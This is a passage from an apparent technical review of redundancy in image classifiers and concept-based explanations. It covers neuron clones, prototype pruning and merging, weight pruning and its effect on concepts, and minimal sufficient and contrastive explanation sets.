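For large enough subsets, the prediction explained almost all of the variance ($R^2$ close to 1). In small subsets, the residuals (the differences between predicted and actual activations) were correlated across neurons, which suggests that the subset lacked some feature that those neurons share. In larger subsets, these correlations nearly vanished, so the residuals looked like independent noise.

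A subset that passes these tests and still fits the training data with almost no error is a *clone*. The critical size was about 50 neurons for parity MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, so the layers had room for about ten clones for parity MNIST and five for each CIFAR dataset. This is strong evidence for premise 3 at the level of large subsets. It doesn't show that any two individual neurons are alike, because each neuron in one clone may correspond to a weighted sum of many neurons in another.

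### Wide networks without clones

Some very large networks had no clones. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the error of its subsets no longer followed the square-root law and the residuals stayed correlated. They also found no clones in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 neurons in the final layer. A subset containing half of those neurons reconstructed the layer less accurately than much smaller subsets did in the CIFAR networks.

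| | Wide-ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 | The same without weight decay | Widest ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer neurons | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| More parameters than training pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide enough to interpolate | Yes | Yes | Training error about 8% |
| Clones | Yes | No | No |

Whether a network has clones also depends on how long it is trained. On CIFAR-10, the correlations between residuals fell until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. (An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.) Over the next 20 epochs, the larger subsets also reached zero training error. If training had stopped early, a network of the same size would have had no clones.

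Clones also don't depend simply on the width of their own layer. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the final layer of a narrow network, the test error didn't fall and the layer didn't become redundant. When they kept the final layer at 128 neurons and widened the earlier layers, 16 random final-layer neurons were enough to fit the training set almost perfectly. Clones are thus good evidence that the whole network is wider than it needs to be to fit its training data. Their absence is much weaker evidence of a small network, since the training procedure or a harder task may instead explain it.

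### Copies that average out noise

Doimo and colleagues argue that as a network is made wider, it first learns new features and then makes noisy copies of them, and that averaging over the copies improves its predictions. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Test error was 4.8% for networks with 128 final-layer neurons, already slightly above the critical size, and 3.9% for those with 512. The wider network has more capacity than it needs to fit the training pictures. But if the task is to classify new pictures as accurately as possible, the extra capacity is useful, and premise 4 is wrong about these copies.

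Averaging would produce the square-root law, but the law isn't direct proof that the copies cause the improvement. A wider network also differs in its earlier layers, and removing weight decay changes much more than the copies. Casper and colleagues also found many redundant units in networks that had memorised randomly labelled pictures, where there is nothing to generalise. Redundancy can therefore arise without improving predictions on new pictures.

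Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, propose that redundancy helps up to an optimal level. In one version of their theory, they measure it by how far the joint distribution $p$ of a set of variables, such as activations, departs from independence:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{p_1(x_1) \cdots p_n(x_n)}\right]$$

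The redundancy $R$ is zero if the variables are independent. Too little redundancy would lose structure in the data, and too much would make the variables nearly identical. The experiments mainly illustrate the theory, using masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. Whether classifiers have a similar optimum between these extremes remains open.

### Redundant for one task but not another

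Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, also picked neurons at random, but tested them on new tasks. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random part of the final hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on it. With 20% of a ResNet-50's neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with the full layer. They call this *diffused redundancy*, because almost any sufficiently large subset works, and measure it by

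$$\text{DR} = 1 - \frac{f}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $f$ is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that keeps, on average, a given share of the full layer's accuracy. For a share of 90%, the ResNet-50 scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and on 37 breeds of pets, 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.20 on 102 kinds of flowers. About 205 of its 2,048 neurons were therefore enough for CIFAR-10, but the flowers required about 1,640.

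These results are compatible with the absence of clones in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, because the two studies used different tests. Doimo and colleagues tested subsets on ImageNet itself, without retraining, and required almost no loss of information. Nanda and colleagues used tasks with far fewer classes, trained a new classifier for each subset and accepted a loss of accuracy. A layer can be much wider than CIFAR-10 requires without being wide enough to encode ImageNet redundantly. Anyone who calls a network too large because an explanation repeats a concept would therefore have to specify the task.

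The redundancy still depended partly on width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and with eight neurons a classifier needed about 90% of the layer. Average accuracy also understates the effect of dropping neurons on some classes. The loss in accuracy was mostly in a few classes, so the discarded neurons may have carried information that those classes needed.

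### The same width with more or less redundancy

Casper and colleagues varied the width of several networks from a quarter to four times the standard size. In most of them, the number of redundant units, prunable units or both more than doubled whenever the width doubled, so these units made up a growing share of the network. Width is clearly one cause of redundancy, but the starting weights also matter. AlexNets of the same width developed more prunable units with one common method of setting the random starting weights and more redundant units with another.

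The training algorithm can also produce copies. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of pictures, which makes the adjustments noisy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that this noise can drive large networks towards simpler ones in which some neurons vanish or become redundant. More noise strengthens this effect. Two networks of equal size could therefore have different numbers of copies because they were trained with different settings, such as batch size.

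Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, seems an obvious cause of copies, since a feature that depends on one neuron would often be missing. The evidence is mixed:

- Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found almost no effect on diffused redundancy.
- Casper and colleagues found only modest effects of dropout, and also of weight decay.
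- Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout reduced the number of features in small networks by up to half. They suspect that each feature occupied several neurons and left less room for others.

Weight decay had a weak effect in *Frivolous Units* but is decisive for clones. Different measures may explain part of this contrast. Casper and colleagues counted a unit as redundant if removing it from the layer left at most 5% of the variance unexplained, whereas clones must also leave uncorrelated residuals and follow the square-root law.

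Orthogonality penalties are meant to remove redundancy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed that filters in a ResNet-34 became more similar to one another in deeper layers. They added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \text{Conv}(K, K) - I \rVert^2$$

$\text{Conv}(K, K)$ compares every filter in a layer with every other filter at each relevant shift, and $I$ is the result when the filters are perpendicular. The penalty made the filters less similar without changing the number of parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.3% to 78.1% for ResNet-18 and from 78.5% to 79.5% for ResNet-50, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about one point.

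Similar filters are therefore not a fixed consequence of a network's size, and reducing their similarity can help. This doesn't refute the idea that clones average out noise, because the penalty acts on individual filters rather than on large subsets of final-layer neurons. Nanda and colleagues tried a related penalty that discourages correlated activations in the final layer, and diffused redundancy hardly changed. But they tested only one penalty strength, and a stronger one might have had more effect.

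### From neurons to listed concepts

The studies of clones, diffused redundancy and similar filters measure neurons or weights, not the concepts that an explanation lists. Copies of a neuron don't necessarily produce repeated concepts, because an extractor can describe identical neurons with one vector.

The datasets also hardly overlap. Doimo and colleagues found clones in networks trained on the tiny CIFAR images and on handwritten digits. Researchers mostly demonstrate concept-based explanations on detailed photographs from datasets such as CUB and ImageNet, and the search for clones failed on ImageNet.

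Bereska and colleagues come closer to connecting the two, because they count features that a sparse autoencoder has extracted. They calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the number of *effective features* as

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Two features with equal shares give $F = 2$. The researchers applied this measure to ResNet-18s of full, half and quarter width trained on CIFAR-10, mainly to study adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. Adversarial training greatly increased the number of effective features in the deeper layers of the full-width network, and the increase was smaller in narrower networks. But $F$ doesn't distinguish new concepts from copies. If the autoencoder splits one of the two features into identical halves, the shares become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and $F$ rises to 2.83 although the network represents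 nothing new.

Removing extracted features together is a better test of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports such an experiment on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. The effect of removing two features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper interprets this as redundancy and suggests that redundancy is a general property of overparameterised models. However, the overlap is weak evidence that the features back each other up, because interchangeable features would give a ratio above 1. The experiment also tested only one size of the model, so it can't link the overlap to size.

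To link neurons to concepts, a researcher would train one image classifier at many widths, from well below the critical width to well above it. A subset of ImageNet might be suitable, with few enough classes for the wider networks to interpolate and images detailed enough to show parts such as beaks and necks. At each width, the researcher would test for clones, extract concepts with the same methods and rule for choosing their number, and then remove similar concepts separately and together while recording the class scores. The experiment would need several random seeds and versions with and without weight decay.

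If premise 4 is right, interchangeable concepts should appear only above the critical width. If they are also common below it, premise 4 is wrong, at least for that definition of overparameterised. If their number changes more with weight decay than with width, they are better evidence of how the network was trained than of its size.

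## Whether redundant concepts can be removed

Premise 5, the practical part of the argument, is that someone could remove the copies without loss. Researchers have tested it by removing prototypes and by removing weights. Deleting a prototype takes an entry out of the explanation, whereas deleting weights usually leaves every unit in place with fewer connections, so the network may still contain all its concepts.

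In a part-prototype network, even deleting exact copies can change the prediction, because the class score is a sum of the prototypes' contributions. If five identical neck prototypes each add 3 points to a grebe's class score, deleting four of them removes 12 points. Multiplying the fifth prototype's weight by five restores those points, so Premise 5 is true of exact copies only if the remaining weights are adjusted in this way.

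### ProtoPNet's pruning rule

Chen and colleagues proposed a pruning rule for ProtoPNet to remove background prototypes, not copies. For each prototype, the rule finds the $k$ nearest patches in the training pictures, counts how many come from the prototype's own class, and deletes the prototype if the count is below a threshold $\tau$. With $k = 6$ and $\tau = 5$, an albatross prototype stays if at least five of its six nearest patches come from albatrosses. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a prototype whose neighbours belong to several species usually shows something like sky or branches.

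All five of the grebe's neck prototypes would pass this test if their nearest patches all showed grebes. A prototype of a pale belly might fail, because many species have pale bellies. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) inspected the prototypes the rule had deleted and found that about 30% showed meaningful parts of the bird or car. Schlinge and colleagues also concluded that the rule doesn't simply remove background prototypes. In their tests, it reduced the number of prototypes only slightly.

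In *ProtoMIL*, Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues (2021) applied a version of the rule to microscope slides of tissue. Each slide has one label but may contain thousands of patches, so their network weights the patches by estimated importance before classifying the slide. They set $k$ to 6, let an algorithm choose a threshold that removed at most 40% of the prototypes, and then retrained the network's final layers.

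| Dataset | Prototypes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue (Bisque) | 20 → 13.6 | 76.7% → 73.0% | 0.886 → 0.867 |
| Colon tissue | 20 → 15.7 | 81.3% → 81.8% | 0.932 → 0.880 |
| Breast cancer (Camelyon16) | 10 → 6.4 | 87.3% → 85.9% | 0.935 → 0.937 |
| Lung cancer types | 10 → 7.6 | 83.7% → 81.1% | 0.918 → 0.880 |
| Kidney cancer types | 10 → 6.2 | 94.7% → 91.5% | 0.988 → 0.955 |

The rule removed about 30% of the prototypes on average. The paper concludes that this usually causes no noticeable loss, which is somewhat generous, since the AUC fell by more than 0.03 on three of the five datasets. The kidney result may be better than it looks, because the figures before pruning are identical to those that the paper gives elsewhere for a rival method. The paper lists the unpruned ProtoMIL at 92.8% and 0.961, and the pruned results are only slightly worse than that.

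For the colon slides, the researchers suspect that patches showing different kinds of cell nuclei lie close together in activation space because the nuclei look so alike. The rule would then delete useful prototypes because their neighbours have mixed labels, much as it would delete the pale belly.

### Merging prototypes

ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes instead of deleting those with mixed neighbours. The procedure has five steps:

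1. Train a ProtoPNet in the usual way.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of prototypes.
3. Select the most similar pairs, enough to merge about 5% of the prototypes (10% and 15% in other tests).
4. In each pair, delete one prototype and add its final weights to those of the other, which then serves both classes.
5. Retrain the final layer for 25 iterations and return to step 2.

The distance between two prototype vectors would be a poor measure for step 2, because ProtoPNet's separation term pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same feature. ProtoPShare therefore compares how the prototypes respond to the training pictures:

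$$\text{sim}(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \left(g_x(p) - g_x(q)\right)^2}$$

Here $g_x(p)$ is the highest similarity between prototype $p$ and any patch of training image $x$. Suppose a sparrow's belly prototype scores 3, 1 and 0.5 on three images, and a warbler's belly prototype scores 2.8, 1.1 and 0.5. The squared differences add up to 0.05, so the similarity between the two prototypes is 20, however far apart their vectors are. A beak prototype that scores 0.5, 3 and 1 has a similarity of only about 0.1 to the sparrow's belly prototype.

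Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people pairs of prototypes, some chosen by this measure and others by vector distance. In 285 comparisons, people found the pair chosen by this measure more consistent 195 times and the pair chosen by vector distance 61 times, and were undecided 29 times. In one case, the procedure merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes into a single prototype representing a belly brighter than the wings.

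The table compares merged networks on the bird dataset with ProtoPNets that had the smaller number of prototypes from the start.

| Convolutional network | Prototypes left out of 2,000 | Accuracy after merging | ProtoPNet trained with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% |

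Starting with many prototypes and merging them works better than starting with few, so extra prototypes can help during training even if most of them can be removed afterwards. Merging probably lowered accuracy, because full ProtoPNets reached 76.1% to 80.2% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Merging fewer prototypes per step preserved more accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in every network once merging passed a critical point.

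These results are weaker evidence of copies than they seem, because merging random pairs also worked surprisingly well, even after it removed half of the prototypes. Random pairs are mostly not copies, so the network must have tolerated the loss for other reasons, such as the retraining of the final layer or evidence from the remaining prototypes.

The similarity measure can also pair prototypes that aren't copies, because it uses only the highest score in each picture, not the location of the match. In the earlier example, the prototypes for snow and skis could merge, and the network could then misjudge a snowmobile in a showroom. Rymarczyk and colleagues prove that merging can't change a prediction when the predicted class has a large enough lead, but the proof assumes that the merged prototypes lie close together in activation space, so it doesn't cover the distant pairs that the measure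 was designed to find.

*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) uses probability distributions instead of single vectors as prototypes, and reports a much higher removal rate. Removing about 90% of the prototypes from a network trained on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. The researchers had expected some prototypes to be uninformative, so this figure too may include useless prototypes as well as copies.

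### Testing whether a prototype is dispensable

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, test directly whether a network can do without a particular prototype. They keep the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and look for all settings $w$ of the final weights that fit the training pictures nearly as well as the best setting $w^*$. Close to $w^*$, the training loss $\ell$ rises roughly as a quadratic function, so the acceptable settings fill an ellipsoid:

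$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

The number $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss, and the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Prototype $j$ is dispensable if the ellipsoid contains a set of weights with $w_j = 0$. If two prototypes are exact copies, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the loss, so the ellipsoid is very long in that direction and easily reaches a point where one copy has no weight. But a prototype can also be dispensable without having a copy. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different prototype.

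In an experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, removing flawed prototypes lowered accuracy much less when the remaining weights were adjusted. They added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species, and 31 participants removed the prototypes that detected the squares, about 81 each on average. Setting the weights of these prototypes to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Choosing new weights for the others from the ellipsoid reduced the drop to 0.5 points, and ordinary retraining of the final layer reduced it to 0.6.

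They also examined a network that sorted skin lesions into seven categories using 21 prototypes. Ten prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype's reasoning. The researchers could remove nine of these, and accuracy rose slightly from 70.4% to 71.0%. The ellipsoid contained no setting that gave the tenth a weight of zero, and when they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%. All ten had looked dispensable to a person, so appearance alone is not a safe basis for deleting a prototype.

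### Fewer weights with the same concepts

*Magnitude pruning* removes the individual weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least. Researchers often combine it with the *lottery ticket* procedure, named after the hypothesis that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone. They train the network, delete a fixed share of the weights, smallest first, reset the rest to the values they had before or early in training, and train again, repeating the cycle several times. If every round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, eight rounds leave $0.8^8$, or 16.8%, of the original weights.

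Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to three ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. After pruning, they used Network Dissection to label 2,048 units near the output, and counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap with a human label exceeded 0.05. The numbers of interpretable units and distinct concepts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, and accuracy matched the original network's up to that point. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was about one point lower, and the number of interpretable units had begun to fall.

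Deleting more than 80% of the weights, which were not needed for accuracy, left both the number of interpretable units and the number of distinct concepts stable, so the average number of units per concept hardly changed. If the deleted weights had mainly supported copies, the number of interpretable units should have fallen while the number of distinct concepts stayed the same.

A concept doesn't depend on every weight of the unit that represents it. A wing detector with 500 incoming weights may lose the 400 smallest and still respond to wings. Being able to remove weights therefore doesn't imply that concepts can be removed. Frankle and Bau didn't delete any units, so their result is also compatible with clones.

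Individual units can change even when the totals stay stable. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, almost 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those kept their concept. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept the same label. Retraining alone could cause some of these changes.

Labels are also an imperfect sign that a network uses a concept. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and examined it after resetting the surviving weights to their random initial values, before any retraining. The number of interpretable units rose as more weights were pruned, and many of the new labels were simple, such as colours. The pruning pattern apparently preserved some information from training, but the network could not yet classify images.

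### Different or mixed concepts after pruning

Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, asked whether a network still relies on the same concepts after pruning. They pruned a ResNet-50 trained to classify birds and another network trained to classify skin lesions over 15 rounds, deleting 10% of the weights in each round. At each stage, they predicted named concepts from the network's activations, trained a linear classifier to predict the class from these concepts, and listed the three concepts with the largest weights in that classifier.

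The original list for the house sparrow was a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown primary colour. With 23% of the network's weights left, the list was a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. The new list for malignant skin lesions included a typical pigment network, which dermatologists don't regard as a sign of malignancy and which had been first on the original list for benign lesions.

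By then, pruning had badly damaged the bird network. Its accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of its weights were left, so it isn't surprising its concepts changed. Some lists also changed after the first round of pruning, but this is weak evidence that the network had changed its reasoning. Many bird concepts, such as a grey breast and grey underparts, are strongly correlated, so their weights in a linear classifier are partly arbitrary. Training the unpruned network twice would show how much the lists vary by chance.

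In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found that pruning changed a network's concepts with almost no loss of accuracy. Their ResNet-18 classified images from ten ImageNet classes with 84.2% accuracy before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of its weights removed. At each stage, they used CRAFT to extract ten concepts for "parachute". The original concepts were mostly distinct, such as brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky, and stayed so with 10% or 20% of the weights removed. From 30% onwards, concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water scenes, folds of fabric and other textures. At 70%, the top concept still showed parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant.

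In this network, pruning seems to have mixed concepts together instead of removing redundant ones. The only evidence is the researchers' visual judgement of one class. CRAFT also extracted a new set of concepts from each network, so some of the mixing may come from the factorisation rather than the pruning.

Moderate pruning looks better when judged by heatmaps. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues measured how much of a heatmap fell inside the object's outline, and looked for "sweet spots" where both this share and accuracy improved. ResNet-18 had one with 15% of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 had one with 25.8% removed. A Swin transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50%, where one measure got worse, and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 had none.

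A heatmap that stays inside the object's outline is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the network's concepts are clearer. If the network uses the snow behind a snowmobile, an accurate heatmap should extend beyond the vehicle. Suwal and colleagues also found that some heatmap measures improved at pruning levels where the parachute concepts had become mixed, so the two kinds of evidence can conflict.

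### A control without pruning

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) added a control that helps explain the conflicting results. Researchers usually retrain a network after pruning, and retraining may itself change the concepts. Zhang therefore compared pruned versions of DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with a version that was retrained in the same way but not pruned.

One measure, based on the AUC, was how well the most important units for a class separated its pictures from others. The original network scored 0.853. Retraining alone lowered this to 0.773, while pruning 70% of the weights and retraining the same way gave 0.791. Comparing the pruned network only with the original would therefore have made pruning look responsible for a loss that retraining caused.

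Zhang also looked for *class circuits*, small sets of activations that reproduce the network's decisions about one class when all other activations are replaced by their averages. The circuits contained 15.0% of the activations in the original network and 15.8% in the pruned one, so pruning did not make the decisions simpler.

| Study | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy | Concepts or circuits |
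|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 83% | Unchanged | Same number of labelled units |
| Ghosh and Batmanghelich | ResNet-50, birds | About 72% | 84.8% → 48% | Different concepts in the top three |
| Suwal and colleagues | ResNet-18, ten classes | 70% | 84.2% → 84.0% | Mixed concepts for one class |
| Zhang | DeiT-III, ImageNet | 70% | Within a few points | Slightly larger circuits |

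The first two results are compatible, because Frankle and Bau also saw concepts disappear once accuracy fell. The third conflicts with the first, because the concepts changed while accuracy held steady. But the number of labelled units can stay constant while combinations of units change, and CRAFT extracts such combinations. The networks and datasets also differ greatly in size. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same pruned networks, with Zhang's control and several random seeds.

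### Losses behind a stable average

Average accuracy can change little even when accuracy on a few classes drops sharply. On CIFAR-100, a loss of 20 percentage points on one class and none on the other 99 lowers the average by only 0.2 points. The CIFAR-100 prototype result above therefore doesn't rule out that some class lost prototypes needed to recognize it.

Zhang removed 70% of the transformer's weights without retraining and found that the damage varied widely between classes. The worst affected class was the American alligator, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator's original circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the deleted weights in each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from random activations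 or other classes' circuits reversed at most 42%. So weights that look unimportant for the network as a whole can be important for a single class.

Retraining usually repairs much of this damage, which makes the alligator an extreme case. But in retrained networks with 90% of their weights removed, classes with larger original circuits tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Average accuracy also fell by about 20 points in those networks, so this doesn't establish that some classes can lose a lot of accuracy while the average stays stable.

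Removing weights can also leave a network without backups. Zhang replaced a random 10% of the activations with their averages and measured how much accuracy remained. The original network kept 76% of its accuracy and the retrained control 74%. Networks with 70% of their weights removed kept only 50% to 55%, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. The deleted weights had contributed little to ordinary test accuracy, but they had apparently helped the network cope with damage, as one would expect if some of them supported redundant features.

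Cassano and colleagues tested pruned networks on 17 sets of distorted pictures, such as silhouettes and pictures with altered colours or added noise. Accuracy generally declined as they removed more weights, and ResNet-50 and Swin lost more accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 and ViT-B/32. At some pruning levels, however, ResNet-18 became more accurate on silhouettes and on pictures with altered colours.

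Merging prototypes did not have a similar drawback. When Rymarczyk and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast, colours or perspective of bird photographs, ProtoPShare with 600 prototypes did slightly better than a ProtoPNet with 1,400. This may be because merging leaves the convolutional layers intact, including any backup features there.

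## Minimal sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction

Pruning shows how a network performs without some of its concepts, usually averaged over many pictures. For a single picture, researchers can look for a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other concepts take. This kind of explanation is a claim that is either true or false, such as "with these two concepts at their present values, the network must predict 'albatross'", rather than a set of importance scores.

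### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Suppose a picture has the concept values $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and the classifier $\kappa$ assigns it to class $c$. A set $S$ of concepts is a *sufficient set* if every possible combination of values $x$ that agrees with the picture on $S$ leads to the same class:

$$\forall x:\; (x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

A set of concepts that guarantees a prediction is minimal if no smaller part of it gives the same guarantee. A minimal set of this kind is usually called an *abductive explanation*, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also lists the names "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason".

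A set $T$ is a *contrastive set* if changing only the concepts in $T$ can change the class:

$$\exists x:\; (x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin T) \;\text{ and }\; \kappa(x) \neq c$$

A set of concepts that guarantees a prediction is minimal if no smaller part of it also guarantees that prediction. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. In an example from *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

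Every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could change the class without changing anything in the sufficient set, which would contradict the guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the stronger result that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a concept with every minimal contrastive set, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. So a concept belongs to some minimal sufficient set only if it also belongs to some minimal contrastive set.

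### When one wing is enough

In the earlier albatross example, $n$ identical wing detectors and one beak detector produce the score

$$S = 4\max(w_1, \dots, w_n) + b$$

Suppose all activations lie between 0 and 1, all are 1 in the photograph, and the network predicts "albatross" if the score is at least 4. One wing detector at 1 keeps the score at 4 or more even if every other activation drops to 0. Each wing detector is therefore a minimal sufficient set by itself, which gives $n$ equally valid explanations. The class can change only if all $n$ wing detectors weaken, so the only minimal contrastive set contains all of them.

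| Score needed | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any one wing detector | All $n$ wing detectors |
| 5 | Any one wing detector with the beak | The beak; all $n$ wing detectors |

With the threshold at 4, the beak adds a point to the score but is in none of the minimal sets, so it makes no difference to the class of this photograph.

A user who sees only one minimal sufficient set, such as "wing detector 3", can't tell that the network has other wing detectors that would also guarantee the prediction. The explanation would be the same with two detectors or fifty, so it avoids the problem with Shapley values, which shrink as copies are added. Showing the minimal contrastive set as well would reveal the redundancy, because that set lists all the detectors that would have to fail together for the prediction to change.

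Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, discuss a classifier equivalent to the case with two detectors. They object that the standard definition lets every feature vary independently, which exact copies can't do because they always have the same value. The $n$ explanations therefore apply to the same pictures, and their "preferred" explanations keep only one of them. The result is easier to read, but the list of sufficient sets no longer shows that the other copies exist.

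### Why the search is expensive

If each of $m$ concepts can be present or absent, there are $2^m$ sets to consider, and testing one set may require trying every combination of the concepts outside it. This test is co-NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists only if P = NP.

Even with a fast test, listing every explanation would be impractical because there can be exponentially many. Here is a bird version of an abstract example from Cooper and Amgoud. Suppose a classifier uses only the concept "wing", which is present exactly when at least 10 of 20 feather concepts are. For a picture with all 20 feathers, any ten of them guarantee the class, so there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets in addition to "wing" itself. Cooper and Amgoud keep only the explanation that applies to the most pictures, here "wing", but checking that no other explanation applies more widely is harder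 still.

Testing explanations only on a sample of pictures is faster and takes polynomial time, but the explanations may not hold for other pictures. In a sample of mice and eagles, "milks its young" guarantees "mammal" and "lays eggs" guarantees "not a mammal". A platypus does both, so at least one of these guarantees must fail outside the sample.

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the cost by making assumptions about the network or by exploiting its structure.

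### Erasing named concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes each picture with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. CLIP's text encoder supplies a direction for each word, and learned linear maps translate between CLIP's activation space and the classifier's. To test a set of concepts, the method erases others from the picture's activations and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class.

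With 300 concepts, a full test could require checking almost $2^{300}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume *monotonicity*, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. A single test is then enough to check a set, by erasing every concept outside it and seeing whether the predicted class stays the same.

They compare three search algorithms:

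- The first tries every set of one or two concepts.
- The second proposes a set that shares a concept with every contrastive set found so far. If the proposal passes the test, the algorithm trims it to a minimal sufficient set. If it fails, the concepts outside it form a contrastive set, and the algorithm trims that instead.
- The third takes explanations that the second has found for some pictures and tries them on others with the same prediction.

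The researchers applied these algorithms to ResNet-18, VGG19 and CLIP itself, using satellite images and photographs from ten classes. With the two faster of their three erasure methods, the second algorithm took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 pictures. The third algorithm took about five hours with one of these two methods, but found many more explanations. Pictures of cars that ResNet-18 classified correctly had an average of 548 sufficient sets each, and pictures of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture had an average of 10,234. These are too many to read, but for most groups of pictures, a selection of ten or fewer explanations included at least one for every picture.

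These counts don't measure how many copies a network contains, because they depend on the vocabulary. Before the search, Canizales and colleagues had also removed one of any two words whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which eliminated the closest duplicates. Words with related meanings may not be redundant either. When VGG19 misclassified deer as cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" and "bus" changed the prediction in every picture. Either the prediction depended on all four concepts, or erasing one also weakened the others, which the paper acknowledges can happen.

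The monotonicity assumption often fails. Canizales and colleagues took the most widely applicable sufficient sets and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of tests, depending on the group of images. The lowest figure was for rivers that ResNet-18 misclassified as cropland. Many of these sets therefore usually preserve the prediction but don't guarantee it.

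The contrastive sets are more reliable because the method directly observes the change of class, but they may not be minimal. The trimming step removes one concept at a time, so without monotonicity it can stop at a set of three even when one of the three would have been enough.

### Worst cases in the final layer

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, don't need the monotonicity assumption, because they work only with the final linear layer. Each unit that feeds into this layer counts as a concept, and its activation must lie between 0 and 1. For the predicted class and a rival $k$, let $\Delta_q^{(k)}$ be the difference between the two classes' weights for unit $q$, and $\delta^{(k)}$ the difference between their constant terms. If only the units in $S$ keep their values, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

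$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta^{(k)} + \sum_{q \in S} v_q\,\Delta_q^{(k)} + \sum_{q \notin S} \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big)$$

For each rival class, every unit outside $S$ takes its worst-case value, which is 0 if the unit supports the predicted class and 1 if it supports the rival. $S$ is sufficient if the predicted class still leads every rival. Checking this requires one sum per rival instead of a search through all combinations of values.

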